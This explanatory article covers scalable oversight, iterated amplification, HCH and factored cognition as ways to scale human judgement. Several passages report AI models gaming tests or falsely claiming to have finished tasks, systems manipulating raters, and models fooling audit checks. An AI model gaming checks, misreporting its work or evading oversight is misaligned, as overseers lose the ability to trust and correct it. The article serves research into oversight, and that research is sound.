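# Iterated amplification, factored cognition and forecasting as ways to scale human judgement

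## Why does human judgement need to be scaled?

Scaling human judgement means getting a careful judge's verdict, or something close to it, on many more cases than the judge has time to examine. For example, a reviewer might mark research papers from 1 to 10. Her colleagues trust her marks more than anyone's, and she spends forty hours on each paper, checking the data and reading the earlier work. Working full time, she can mark about fifty papers a year, in a field that publishes thousands. Extra reviewers would apply their own standards. If she skimmed the papers instead, her marks would lose the careful checking that makes them valuable.

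People who build and check AI systems face the same shortage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI now writes 75% or more of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of such work to overwhelm human reviewers long before its content goes beyond what experts can follow. In the leading open-source AI projects they examined, code output rose while human reviewers left fewer comments per line. Comments per line is a rough gauge of attention, since automated review could account for part of the fall, but the fall fits accounts from insiders such as Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who has written that he barely looks at raw code any more.

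### Where a training signal comes from

AI systems also need judgements to learn. A language model first learns to continue text, and its developers then make it useful by training it with demonstrations, ratings or automatic checks, often all three in turn.

Demonstrations are examples of good answers for the model to imitate. InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, learned from roughly 13,000 human-written demonstrations. Developers now often use millions, some of them machine-generated, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). With ratings, people rank several answers to the same request, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. Ordinary training from human feedback therefore already includes a small model that forecasts human judgements.

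Automatic checks remove the need for a human rater. A program compares the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs a piece of code against tests. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, contrasts this kind of program with a learned judge. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes one advantage of using a program, which is that it removes a component that a model could game, though the check shows only whether an attempt succeeded, not where it went wrong. Essays and advice have no answer key. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the recent use of rubrics for these tasks, in which developers list separate criteria and another language model grades the answer on each. Training then depends heavily on how good that grader is.

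*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where such a training signal could come from. The table combines its examples with those in a companion post, OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018).

| Training signal | Source | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | A program scores the result | The score in a game of Go; whether a list of numbers is in order |
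| Human | A person performs the task or rates the performance | Labelling images; driving "well" |
| Beyond human | No program and no single person can supply it | Designing a transit system; setting economic policy; managing the security of a large computer network |

The transit system example shows why tasks beyond human scale need their own row. Anyone can look at two designs and prefer one, so developers could train a model to imitate those preferences, but the designs people prefer may be far from the best. Developers could instead wait to see which designs served their cities well, but each data point would take about ten years.

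Human judgement can also be unreliable on tasks that look ordinary. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call a task "crisp" if experts reliably agree on what counts as success and "fuzzy" if it lacks clear criteria. Deciding whether a picture contains a bus is fuzzy, but people do it well. Deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a new AI system is safe is fuzzy too, and here human judgement is systematically flawed, so more ratings would only repeat the flaw.

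Human judgement can fall short because it takes too much time or because the question is too hard. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, gives both as reasons why supervising AI is difficult. The paper reviewer lacks only time, since she can reach a good verdict on any paper if she has a week. The transit system is too hard for anyone to judge well, even with that much time.

### Why a cheap substitute fails

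When a judgement takes too much work to make every time, people usually replace it with a simpler signal that tends to agree with it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a robot that cleans an office. Its owner cares about how happy they would be with the job after inspecting it closely for a few hours. No one can do that for every training example, so the designers instead check something like whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot can pass that test by hiding the mess. Similarly, if the designers notice that clean offices go with heavy use of bleach and reward the robot for the bleach it uses, it may pour bleach down the drain. Economists call this general pattern Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

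This can happen even without any trickery. Suppose the reviewer skims 1,000 papers and gives each a score equal to its true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. The highest score will then be, on average, about 4.6 units above the mean, and half of that lead, 2.3 units, will be error. For a paper picked at random, the error averages zero. Choosing the paper with the highest score favours papers with large positive errors, and the more selective she is, the larger the error will be on average.

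She still ends up with a good paper in this example, because the errors are accidents. But training reinforces whatever raises the score, so if the error is easier to increase than the quality, the error grows. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a system that maximises its users' reported satisfaction as a stand-in for long-term benefit to society. Such a system might keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training for human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to look.

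Automatic checks have this problem too. Bowkis and colleagues report that, on coding tasks with no possible solution, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Those rates come from deliberately extreme conditions and don't carry over to everyday work, but they do count against the idea that models can't game automatic checks.

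### Fast and slow judgements

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes between fast and slow judgements. A fast judgement takes a person about thirty seconds or less. A slow judgement, such as a jury's verdict or a doctor's advice after a thorough examination, may involve long reasoning, research, experiments and discussion with other people. The distinction depends on time and the use of outside information, regardless of the kind of thinking involved, so a quick bit of algebra still counts as fast.

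Many of the easily collected signals in everyday use are fast judgements. For example, if a student is looking for video lectures, a recommendation system that learns from clicks and "likes" will find lectures that seem useful at first glance. But a lecture can look excellent and still contain many errors, so the student would rather have lectures that another student rated highly after tracking down the sources. Fast and slow judgements often agree, as when a lecture has no sound, so the fast ones are worth collecting as clues to the slow ones.

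Slow judgements are hard to use directly because each one takes so long to make. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page from Ought, a research organisation that worked on using machine learning to support deliberation, gives the example of Mitt Romney's claim that he cut the size of the state's government as governor of Massachusetts. Anyone can guess whether the claim is true, but a confident answer might take five hours of research and would yield only one training example. A million such examples would take five million hours, or about 2,500 people working for a year.

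Researchers call the wider problem *scalable oversight*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* used the phrase mostly for the problem of training a system well when trustworthy evaluation takes so many resources that it is available for only a few of the system's actions. Later writers put more weight on the difficulty of supervising highly capable models. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define scalable oversight as the ability to provide reliable supervision, whether as labels, rewards or critiques, that stays effective after models reach broadly human-level performance.

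They also tested a very simple form of it. People chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering either hard exam questions or questions about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to consult. With this help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The experiment was small, with 100 questions and four people's results per task, after the researchers excluded one participant per task who had outperformed the model without help.

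Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results in a much larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, which put 3,957 safety-relevant questions to human raters. Committees of three were right on 62.5% of them, against 65.3% for a version of Anthropic's Sonnet model. On 12.7% of all the questions, the committees were right and Sonnet was wrong, so the humans had something to add. But on the questions Sonnet got wrong, the committees' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% once they could see its three best candidate answers. The researchers had picked tasks on which models do poorly, so the totals don't describe AI work in general. Even so, AI help that improves people's average accuracy can make them worse at correcting the AI's mistakes, which is what oversight is for. Bodkin and colleagues (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable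 oversight protocol in production.

### Forecasts and how to score them

One way to scale a slow judgement is to ask other people to forecast it. A forecast is a probability, or a set of probabilities over the possible outcomes. For example, a forecaster might put 70% on a reviewer giving a paper an 8, and split the other 30% among the remaining marks. The event that settles the question is its *resolution*, which can be a public fact, such as an election result, or somebody's verdict. *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel* describes a hypothetical group predicting what a trusted judge will say in ten years about how much a policy added to GDP.

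After the question resolves, the organiser scores the forecast. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened. If the reviewer gives an 8, a forecaster who put 70% on that mark scores log₂ 0.7, or about −0.5, using base 2, and one who put 5% on it scores about −4.3. The best possible score is zero, which requires putting 100% on the right outcome. A forecaster who knew nothing and gave each of the ten marks 10% would score about −3.3, which is better than the score for the 5% forecast. A forecaster who put 0% on the outcome that happened scores minus infinity.

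The reason for using a logarithm is that it makes honesty the best policy. Take a question with two outcomes, such as whether the mark will be 8 or higher. The forecaster believes that the chance is *p* but is free to report any number *q*. By their own lights, their expected score is

*p* log₂ *q* + (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *q*).

The slope of this expression as *q* changes is proportional to *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). It is positive when *q* is below *p*, zero when they are equal, and negative when *q* is above *p*, so the expected score is highest when the report is honest. With a true belief of 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of −0.88. Hedging to 50% lowers it to −1.00, while overstating confidence lowers it to −1.10 at 90% and −2.00 at 99%.

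A payment formula with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*, and some plausible formulas lack it. Suppose the organiser awarded points equal to the probability placed on the actual outcome. A forecaster who believes 70% would expect 0.58 points from reporting 70% and 0.70 from claiming certainty, so exaggerating would raise the expected score. Squared error is a proper scoring rule with smaller penalties for confident mistakes, and Evans and colleagues used it when they asked people for probabilities. Under either rule, honesty is guaranteed to be the best strategy only for forecasters who want the highest expected score, and someone trying to win a prize for first place may gamble instead. An honest forecast of the reviewer's mark also reflects her blind spots.

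### Dividing the judgement or predicting it

This leaves two strategies, and the first is to divide the judgement into smaller questions. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a person compares two transit designs by asking which is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. They then split the cost into construction, maintenance and disruption, and estimate the construction cost by finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. People or models answer the small questions, and somebody combines the answers, which includes deciding how much a shorter journey is worth in money. Iterated amplification also trains a model on the combined answers, so that the next round starts with a better model. According to OpenAI, the method assumes that a person who cannot do or judge the whole task can still identify its parts and handle the smallest ones,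 such as checking whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

The other strategy is to predict the judgement without dividing it into parts. Forecasters or a trained model estimate the reviewer's mark for every paper. She examines a few papers, chosen at random, and her marks are used to score the predictions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* sketched the machine-learning version, in which a system observes its true reward only a small fraction of the time and must learn which easily obtained signals predict that reward, and when they stop predicting it.

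Prediction suits the case of the paper reviewer, whose judgements are good but scarce. It is of little use for the transit system until someone can make a judgement worth predicting. Dividing the question into smaller ones could produce such a judgement, if the question can be answered in parts. The two strategies also overlap in practice. Ought describes training a fast model to reproduce the answers of a slower, assisted human as much the same problem as predicting slow judgements.

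## How does iterated amplification work?

Iterated amplification trains a fast model to give the answers that a person reaches slowly with the help of several copies of that model. The person then uses the improved model to reach better answers, which are used to train the model again. Christiano and colleagues described the method in 2018 and tested it on five small problems.

Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the model X. H receives a question, thinks of a smaller question whose answer would help, and passes it to a copy of X. After a fixed number of these exchanges, H writes an answer to the original question. They write Amplifyᴴ(X) for H together with the copies. For instance, the paper reviewer might ask one copy whether a sample is large enough to detect the claimed effect, and another whether earlier studies found the same thing. She then decides how much each answer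 should count towards the mark.

The arrangement is slower than X alone because every answer takes a person's time and several calls to the model. *Distillation* removes this delay by training X to produce the arrangement's answers by itself. Researchers often shorten "iterated distillation and amplification" to IDA.

### The training loop

No one has time to work through every training example, so Christiano and colleagues add a second model, H′, which learns to do the person's part. Four processes run at the same time:

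1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help. The software saves each transcript, which contains the question, every sub-question and sub-answer, and the final answer.
2. H′ trains on the transcripts, learning to predict which sub-question H will ask next and what H will conclude.
3. H′ takes over H's role on a much larger sample of questions. The software saves each question with the answer that Amplifyᴴ′(X) gives.
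4. X trains on these pairs, so that it learns to go from question to answer in one step.

H′ has an easier job than X. It only has to ask useful sub-questions and combine the answers, so it should need far fewer examples than a model that learns the whole task. But it has to keep learning throughout training, because X's answers change and H′ must predict how H would respond to the new ones.

The question is often about something too long for H to read, such as a hundred-page design document. H can then look up small parts of it and ask sub-questions that depend on shorter and shorter passages, until answering one requires only a single fact.

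X can start out giving random answers because H can answer the easiest questions alone. At first, X's replies to H's sub-questions are useless, so Amplifyᴴ(X) is about as good as H without help. X learns to copy the correct answers to the easiest questions, and H can then answer slightly harder ones by splitting them into simple questions that X can now answer. OpenAI described a more orderly version, in which people first demonstrate the smallest tasks and training moves on to larger ones once the model has learned those.

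### Two rounds of an example

One of the 2018 test problems shows how this works. Suppose eight lockers each hold a slip of paper with a locker number on it, and no two slips have the same number.

| Locker | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip inside | 4 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

The task is to say which locker you reach if you start at a given one and follow the slips a given number of times. H can open a locker and read the slip, and H also knows a trick. To take 2*k* steps, take *k* steps and then *k* more from wherever you are. For 2*k* + 1 steps, add one step at the end. If σ(*x*) is the slip in locker *x*, and σᵏ(*x*) is the locker you reach after *k* steps, then

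σ²ᵏ(*x*) = σᵏ(σᵏ(*x*)) and σ²ᵏ⁺¹(*x*) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(*x*))).

In the first round, X guesses. To find the number two steps from locker 1, H opens locker 1, finds a 4, opens locker 4 and finds a 6, which is the correct answer. H can answer three-step questions the same way, without help from X. On a four-step question, H asks X where two steps from locker 1 lead, gets a random number, asks for two steps from there and gets another random number, so the final answer is no better than a guess. X trains on all of these answers, but only the ones for two and three steps follow a pattern it can learn.

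In the second round, H asks the same sub-questions and X now gets them right. Two steps from locker 1 lead to 6, and two steps from 6 lead to 3. H correctly reports 3, and X can learn from that answer. By the end of this round, X can take up to seven steps without help, because H can ask X for three steps, then three more, and take the remaining step by opening a locker. A third round takes X to fifteen steps and a fifth to sixty-three, the most that Christiano and colleagues asked for. H only ever has to halve a number and open a locker. In practice, the rounds overlap because the four processes run at the same time.

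X learns only from questions and final answers, so it doesn't have to solve the problem by halving. For example, lockers 1, 4, 6, 8 and 3 form a loop of five, so sixty-three steps from locker 1 lead to the same place as three steps. A model that learned to use such loops could do without halving. Christiano and colleagues consider this freedom important because solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole. However, people may be unable to follow X's steps, though they can follow H's.

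### From a tree of people to one call

Now suppose that people did all the work. The reviewer spends 15 minutes on a question and passes three sub-questions to colleagues, who each do the same, and so on for five levels below her. The number of consultations is

1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364,

which comes to 91 hours of work for one answer. With ten levels below her, it would be 88,573 consultations, or about eleven years of full-time work.

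Distillation aims to replace the whole tree with one call to a model. If it worked perfectly, the first round would produce a model as good as one person working for 15 minutes. The second round would match a person with three such helpers, for a total of four consultations, and the next four rounds would match 13, 40, 121 and 364 consultations. Six rounds would reproduce the tree, although H never spends more than 15 minutes on a question.

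Training also takes time. If H′ needed 10,000 transcripts, H would spend 2,500 hours producing them, about as long as answering 27 questions with the full tree. So the method makes sense for judgements that people need hundreds or thousands of times.

Distillation also loses some of the group's ability. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (Nguyen, 2020) points out that a round is useful only if amplification adds more than distillation loses. The gain from amplification can be small. Christiano and colleagues say that X can still learn from a group of ten copies that does 10% better than one copy. If ability were a single number and distillation lost 4% of it, then with that 10% gain each round would leave X about 5.6% better, and about thirteen rounds would double its ability. If distillation lost 10%, X would get slightly worse each round.

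Christiano uses the name HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", for the ideal case in which the tree of people has no bottom level. In HCH, a person has a machine that answers any question exactly as that person would if they had the machine. The definition is deliberately circular. In the notation above, HCH = Amplifyᴴ(HCH), so putting one more person on top changes nothing. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) explains that a model trained to imitate the amplified arrangement would reach HCH only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and unlimited training time. No one will build HCH, but it is useful for working out where the training leads. Better imitation won't help with questions on which HCH itself would give bad advice.

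Zhu (2018), in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, distinguishes two versions of HCH. In weak HCH, people can only pass questions down and answers up. In strong HCH, they can also talk to each other directly and share a written memory, so someone who works out a piece of calculus can leave it for the others. Most readers take "HCH" to mean the weak version, but Christiano means the strong one. Zhu also warns against picturing the trained model as a tree of people, because only the amplified group works anything like that.

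### The comparison with AlphaZero

A similar loop had already produced very strong game-playing programs. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, has a neural network that quickly suggests promising moves. A search procedure uses the network many times to explore what might follow each move, and it finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone. The network then trains to predict that move, which makes the next search stronger. The search corresponds to amplification and the training to distillation. The general method is called Expert Iteration, and it doesn't require a program to play against itself, as Christiano points out in a comment on Nguyen's account. His example is MuZero, a later DeepMind program that used the method on single-player games.

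The important difference is that a game has an external objective. The rules of Go determine who won, so a network with bad habits loses games and training corrects it. Nothing comparable determines which of two transit designs is better. In iterated amplification, the only standard is the way H splits the question and combines the answers, so X has to learn what counts as a good answer while learning to produce one. If H consistently gives too little weight to construction costs, X will learn to do the same in every round, and no external result will reveal the mistake.

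### Imitation or reward

In the 2018 experiments, X learned to imitate the amplified arrangement's answers. Alternatively, X can propose answers for the amplified arrangement to rate, and training then reinforces the ones that get high ratings. Hubinger calls the first method imitative amplification and the second approval-based amplification.

A perfect imitator would give only answers that the assisted person would have given, so its limit is HCH, a tree made up entirely of people. A model trained for approval could produce ideas that no person would have had, as long as the assisted person can recognise them as good. This helps when an answer is easier to judge than to find. But the model could also learn to produce convincing but wrong arguments, like the cleaning robot that hides the mess. Hubinger notes that if bad ideas take a long time to show their flaws, approval-based training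 will look better than it is. The limit of approval-based training is a tree in which people alternate with models that maximise approval, and he thinks guaranteeing that such a tree is safe would be difficult. Rating each answer by how close it comes to what the person would have said before seeing it would make the limit HCH again, but would give up the chance of better ideas.

Christiano nevertheless prefers approval, as he says in another comment on Nguyen's account. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, a 2019 interview, he describes distillation as learning something that works well on a reward function the overseer defines. The experiments therefore tested the version that is easier to analyse rather than the one he mostly had in mind.

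According to Zhu, imitation mainly serves to get each new model started. Most of the assurance that the model is safe has to come from reward training, in which the model must also explain its actions in as much detail as the overseer wants. Checking those explanations thoroughly takes a lot of work, so the amplified overseer does it rarely and at random, with a heavy penalty for any sign of subversion. Suppose the checks cover 1% of the model's actions and never miss anything. To make cheating a loss on average, the penalty must be more than 99 times the gain from undetected cheating, or more than 199 times if the checks catch only half of the cheating they examine. No penalty deters a model that can fool every check, so the overseer's ability to understand what it is checking matters most.

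Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed a closely related method, *recursive reward modelling*, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. It repeats ordinary training with a reward model on harder tasks. The first agent (a system that takes actions) learns from human feedback alone, as *AI Alignment* describes, and the agents at each stage help evaluate the next. For example, a city planner might train one agent to estimate construction costs and another to find bottlenecks, and use their reports to score the designs of a third.

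Hubinger treats this as a form of amplification with reward modelling as the distillation step. An agent trained this way can learn long-term strategies that approval of individual steps wouldn't encourage, which makes it more useful and potentially more dangerous. The method assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike and colleagues acknowledge this assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer may be as hard as finding it. They suggest users also ask for an explanation, since an explanation is usually easier to evaluate than to produce.

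### What the 2018 experiments found

Christiano and colleagues chose five problems with known solutions so they could compare X with a model that learned directly from correct answers. They used a hard-coded program in place of H.

| Problem | Question | How the program splits it | Times the program split a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Which locker do *k* steps lead to? | Take half the steps, then half again from there | 7,000 |
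| Sequential assignments | What is the value of *x*, given a list of definitions such as *x* := *f*(*y*, *z*)? | Find *y* and *z*, then look up *f*(*y*, *z*) | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of linked points that contains *x*? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is *y* from *x* in a network of one-way links? | Find the first point on the route, ask how far *y* is from there, add one | 24,000 |
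| Wildcard search | What is the total of *f* over all strings that fit a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |

X learned to solve all five tasks, with at most a modest slowdown compared with the model that was given the correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question. If an expert had to supply the examples, this difference could determine whether the training is affordable. X still trained on a very large number of question-and-answer pairs, but H′ and X generated them.

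Generating those pairs roughly doubled the computation per question, because making a pair took about as much computation as learning from it. Each new pair took three to ten calls to both X and H′, and X trained on it about ten times before discarding it.

The experiments also showed that the training can be stable, even though X trains on answers that depend on X, so bad answers could have led to worse ones. To make training steadier, the researchers answered sub-questions with an average of recent versions of X instead of the latest one. X was always somewhat less accurate than the amplified arrangement it was learning from. At each level of difficulty, the arrangement was slightly less accurate than X was on the easier questions below.

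Christiano and colleagues say their experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real-world questions into sub-questions, or whether a model could learn to imitate the messy way people would do it. They also chose the training questions so that every sub-question would come up reasonably often. In real use, the designers would have to ensure this, and X would get little practice on any sub-question they failed to anticipate. Realistic tasks would probably need many more examples, since H′ might have to be a high-quality language model, which was a greater obstacle in 2018 than it is now.

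For real tasks, they rely on an analogy with human organisations, which often do much better than any one member. Copies of X should be easier to coordinate than employees because they have no office politics or conflicting interests, and it doesn't matter if they work one after another. This is a reasonable argument for dividing up work in general, but colleagues usually know a lot about each other's work, while a copy of X sees only its own sub-question and whatever material it can look up.

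### The argument for safety

The safety argument works by induction. It starts with a person everyone involved trusts and a model that is safe because it is weak or closely imitates that person. If each copy of the model is only trying to help, the person and the copies together should also be trustworthy, and they can do more than the person alone. This group trains and supervises a new model that is stronger than each of the copies but weaker than the group. If the new model is also trustworthy, the person can use copies of it in the next round. Repeating this could eventually produce a model far more capable than any person, with a more capable group supervising the model in every round.

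"Trustworthy" has a narrow meaning in this argument. Christiano aims for *intent alignment*, which means that the system is trying to do what its user wants, though it may fail. In Nguyen's example, a system paints a wall for someone who wants it blue. The system is intent-aligned if it is trying to use the colour the person wants, even if it guesses the wrong colour or paints badly.

Even this could erode over many rounds, as an instruction gets distorted when it passes through a hundred people. Christiano therefore hopes to preserve a simpler property called *corrigibility*, which Zhu describes roughly as being aligned and also extremely cautious about whether one is aligned. A corrigible model checks with its overseer when it is unsure what the overseer would approve of. Christiano's intuition is that corrigibility is easy to learn and that a partly corrigible system will act to become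 more corrigible. If he is right, later rounds could repair small losses instead of adding to them. No one has shown that he is right, and he accepts that he would be far more pessimistic about the whole plan if he were wrong.

The method also has to be competitive: its models must be about as capable and as cheap as those from unsafe methods, or developers will be tempted to use the unsafe ones. Christiano calls this "a key desideratum" in the AI Impacts interview, and Leike and colleagues make it a requirement for their own method. The finished model shouldn't cost more to run, because it answers in one call. Training is more of a problem, since doubling the computation would be a large expense for a company that trains frontier models. It is also unclear whether a model limited to what an assisted person would say or approve can keep up with one without that limit.

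The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The questions that matter can be answered in parts. Hubinger's worry is that some problems may need flashes of insight that no tree of people can reproduce.
- Each round gains more than it loses, and errors don't build up from one round to the next.
- A group of trustworthy helpers is itself trustworthy. Zhu gives a case where it isn't. The user wants to increase YouTube's revenue, so one group of agents sets the goal of increasing views, and another group, unaware of the purpose, achieves this by counting every view three times.
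- The overseer can find out what a new model is doing and why. This requires a much better understanding of neural networks than researchers had when Zhu was writing.
- The model stays safe on rare and unusual inputs. Having several copies vote won't help if the same input misleads all of them.
- The extra cost is small enough that developers will accept it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, doubts that these conditions can all hold together. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), he writes that Christiano's replies often answer one objection in a way that seems to make other difficulties worse, and that he can't see any concrete version in which the whole scheme works. Christiano told AI Impacts that something remains to be established, but he disagrees that the method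 only moves the central difficulty elsewhere. Yudkowsky's objection doesn't show that the method is impossible, but it does identify the lack of a concrete version in which every part works. An induction needs every step to hold, and in 2018 Zhu still listed safe amplification and reliable worst-case behaviour among the plan's major open problems.

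## Can hard judgements be split into small independent questions?

Iterated amplification depends on splitting hard questions into easier ones, and the 2018 experiments didn't test whether people can do that. Ought called the idea *factored cognition*. In its *2018 07 16 progress update*, Ought asked whether a group can answer difficult questions if each member handles a small piece and doesn't "know the big picture". Its later tutorial, *Factored Cognition*, describes breaking reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks".

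To make this question precise, we have to specify how small and how independent the questions must be. Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought described one arrangement in a published talk (Ought, 2018). Each question goes to a different person, who has a page for notes and about 15 minutes. That person can write an answer or send sub-questions to other people, who work in the same way. Each person sees only their own question and the answers to any sub-questions they ask. Nobody works on the problem long enough to build up a private understanding of it, and people communicate only in writing, so a supervisor could in principle check everything they tell each other.

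### What the hypothesis claims

The arrangement has several settings, and changing any of them changes what the hypothesis claims.

| Setting | In Stuhlmüller's examples | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|
| Time per person | About 15 minutes | People can learn more about the problem, but more of their reasoning stays unwritten |
| Context | One question and its sub-answers | People can notice connections, but the pieces are less independent |
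| Length of messages | A sentence or two | People can explain more, but their behaviour is harder to check and automate |
| Use of pointers | Allowed | People can work on things that are too long to read |
| Size of the tree | A budget that each person divides among their sub-questions | More work goes into the answer, at a higher cost |

A pointer is a reference to something too long to fit in a message, such as a novel. Someone asked why the novel's hero crashed his car can pass on the pointer and ask others to check each chapter for a crash. Without pointers, nobody could ask the original question, because it would have to include the whole novel. Answers can also contain pointers, so a group can return a long essay that no single member has read in full.

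The *factored cognition hypothesis* is that, for the hard judgements that matter, a tree of people who each have little time and context can do as well as one capable person who works on the question for as long as it takes. Ought also asks about a stronger version, in which a large enough tree does at least as well as any other systematic way of solving problems. Without the limits on time and context, the hypothesis would be true of every question that people can answer, because one person in the tree could take the whole problem and work on it indefinitely.

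Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- Any computation splits into small steps.
- Useful judgements split at a tolerable cost.
- People can find the split.

All three hold for a rough factual estimate. Suppose a city of a million people wants to know how many bus drivers it needs. One person writes the formula. Daily boardings divided by boardings per bus per hour gives the hours of driving needed each day. Dividing those hours by the hours each driver drives in a day, and then by the share of drivers who work on a given day, gives the number of drivers. Four helpers each estimate one input, giving a low and a high figure, which are invented here for illustration.

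| Sub-question | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| How many boardings are there per day? | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| How many boardings does a bus get per hour? | 25 | 50 |
| How many hours does a driver spend at the wheel per shift? | 6 | 7 |
| What share of drivers work on a given day? | 60% | 70% |

Using the middle of each range (the geometric mean, which suits multiplication and division) gives about 1,170 drivers. Using the figures that push the estimate lowest gives 410, and using those that push it highest gives 3,330. But if the helpers' errors are independent, they partly cancel, and a range of about 600 to 2,250 deserves the same confidence as the helpers' own ranges.

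This works because the formula is obvious before anyone starts and each sub-answer is a number that means the same thing to everyone. The helper who estimates shift lengths doesn't need to know what the figure is for. If the figure is wrong, someone can replace it without redoing the rest.

### Any computation splits

Adding up a long list of numbers shows why the claim about computation is true. One person takes the first number, asks someone else for the sum of the rest, and adds the two. The next person does the same with the remaining numbers. More generally, a group of people can work through the steps of any computer program, because each step is simple enough for someone who doesn't know what the program does.

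Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) describes a demonstration with the lambda calculus, a tiny language that can express any computation. After a person had shown the software how to evaluate two short expressions by asking and answering questions, it could reuse those steps for every later expression, including some that raised one number to the power of another and some that looped forever.

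This claim is therefore safe, but we can learn very little about judgement from it, because nobody has a program for deciding, for example, whether a research paper is good. Stuhlmüller points out that if a group fails on a problem, the reason must be that people couldn't come up with the right program by combining short tasks, not that the group couldn't run it.

### What counts as a tolerable cost

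Some ways of splitting a question are correct but require far too much work. Suppose a question depends on 30 uncertain facts, each true or false. The textbook way to update on new evidence is to list every combination of facts with its probability, cross out the combinations the evidence rules out, and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. Each step is easy, but there are 2³⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion. Even if software did 90% of the work, people would still have to go through about 107 million combinations.

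Ought accepts such drawbacks because distillation would produce a model that gives the tree's answers without anyone running the whole tree. Christiano and colleagues point out that the model could also take shortcuts instead of copying the tree's steps.

This is a good reply to the objection that splitting is inefficient, as long as a model can learn the answers. Stuhlmüller expected that this would almost certainly not work for some subjects, and he did not address how to do it without an exponentially large amount of training data. The reply also doesn't help an organisation that wants people to evaluate a few hundred papers this year, because it would have to pay for the whole tree of questions.

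### Finding the split

Christiano and colleagues' method needs much less than a perfect split, because a model can learn from a group of its copies that does only slightly better than one copy. In the transit system example, even a clumsy list of considerations might be enough.

If people can't think of a good split, they can ask for one. A person can ask "What approach should we take to this problem?" and then ask somebody else to carry out the answer. They can put more work into the first question, or ask how to go about answering it. Stuhlmüller considers this in some ways the most important of his examples, since a method that relied on whatever split first came to mind would never produce very good solutions. However, choosing an approach is itself a hard judgement, and the people who choose it also have 15 minutes each, so the same hypothesis has to hold for the choice.

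A small improvement in one round also doesn't guarantee another in the next. Yudkowsky gives the example of a network that plays Go slightly better the longer it runs. Its designers could train a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps, then run the second for longer and repeat the process. But if the original network stops improving at some point, the training only gets it to that point faster. The process has no outside signal, such as a record of won and lost games, to improve it further.

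Christiano agrees that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He doesn't see this as a serious limit, because he thinks even people with only a short time will eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions that matter. This belief restates the factored cognition hypothesis as a claim about people. The argument that a split only has to help a little makes it plausible that people can find useful splits for the first few rounds, and Christiano offers an intuition for the later ones.

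### Skills that people can't explain

Christiano and colleagues argue that splitting a task is strictly easier than doing it without help. In one sense they must be right, since anyone who can do the whole task can simply do it without asking any subquestions. But the talk that Ought published includes a task that is much harder to split than to do.

The task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. An English speaker can do this at a glance, but that skill doesn't help with a language none of the workers know, and Stuhlmüller wants a method that can go beyond its workers' existing knowledge. The workers would have to use explicit rules to build up the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its phrases. A sentence of 20 words contains 210 runs of consecutive words, which make 21,945 pairs. Working through them all would be tedious, but writing the rules for what each combination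 means would be harder.

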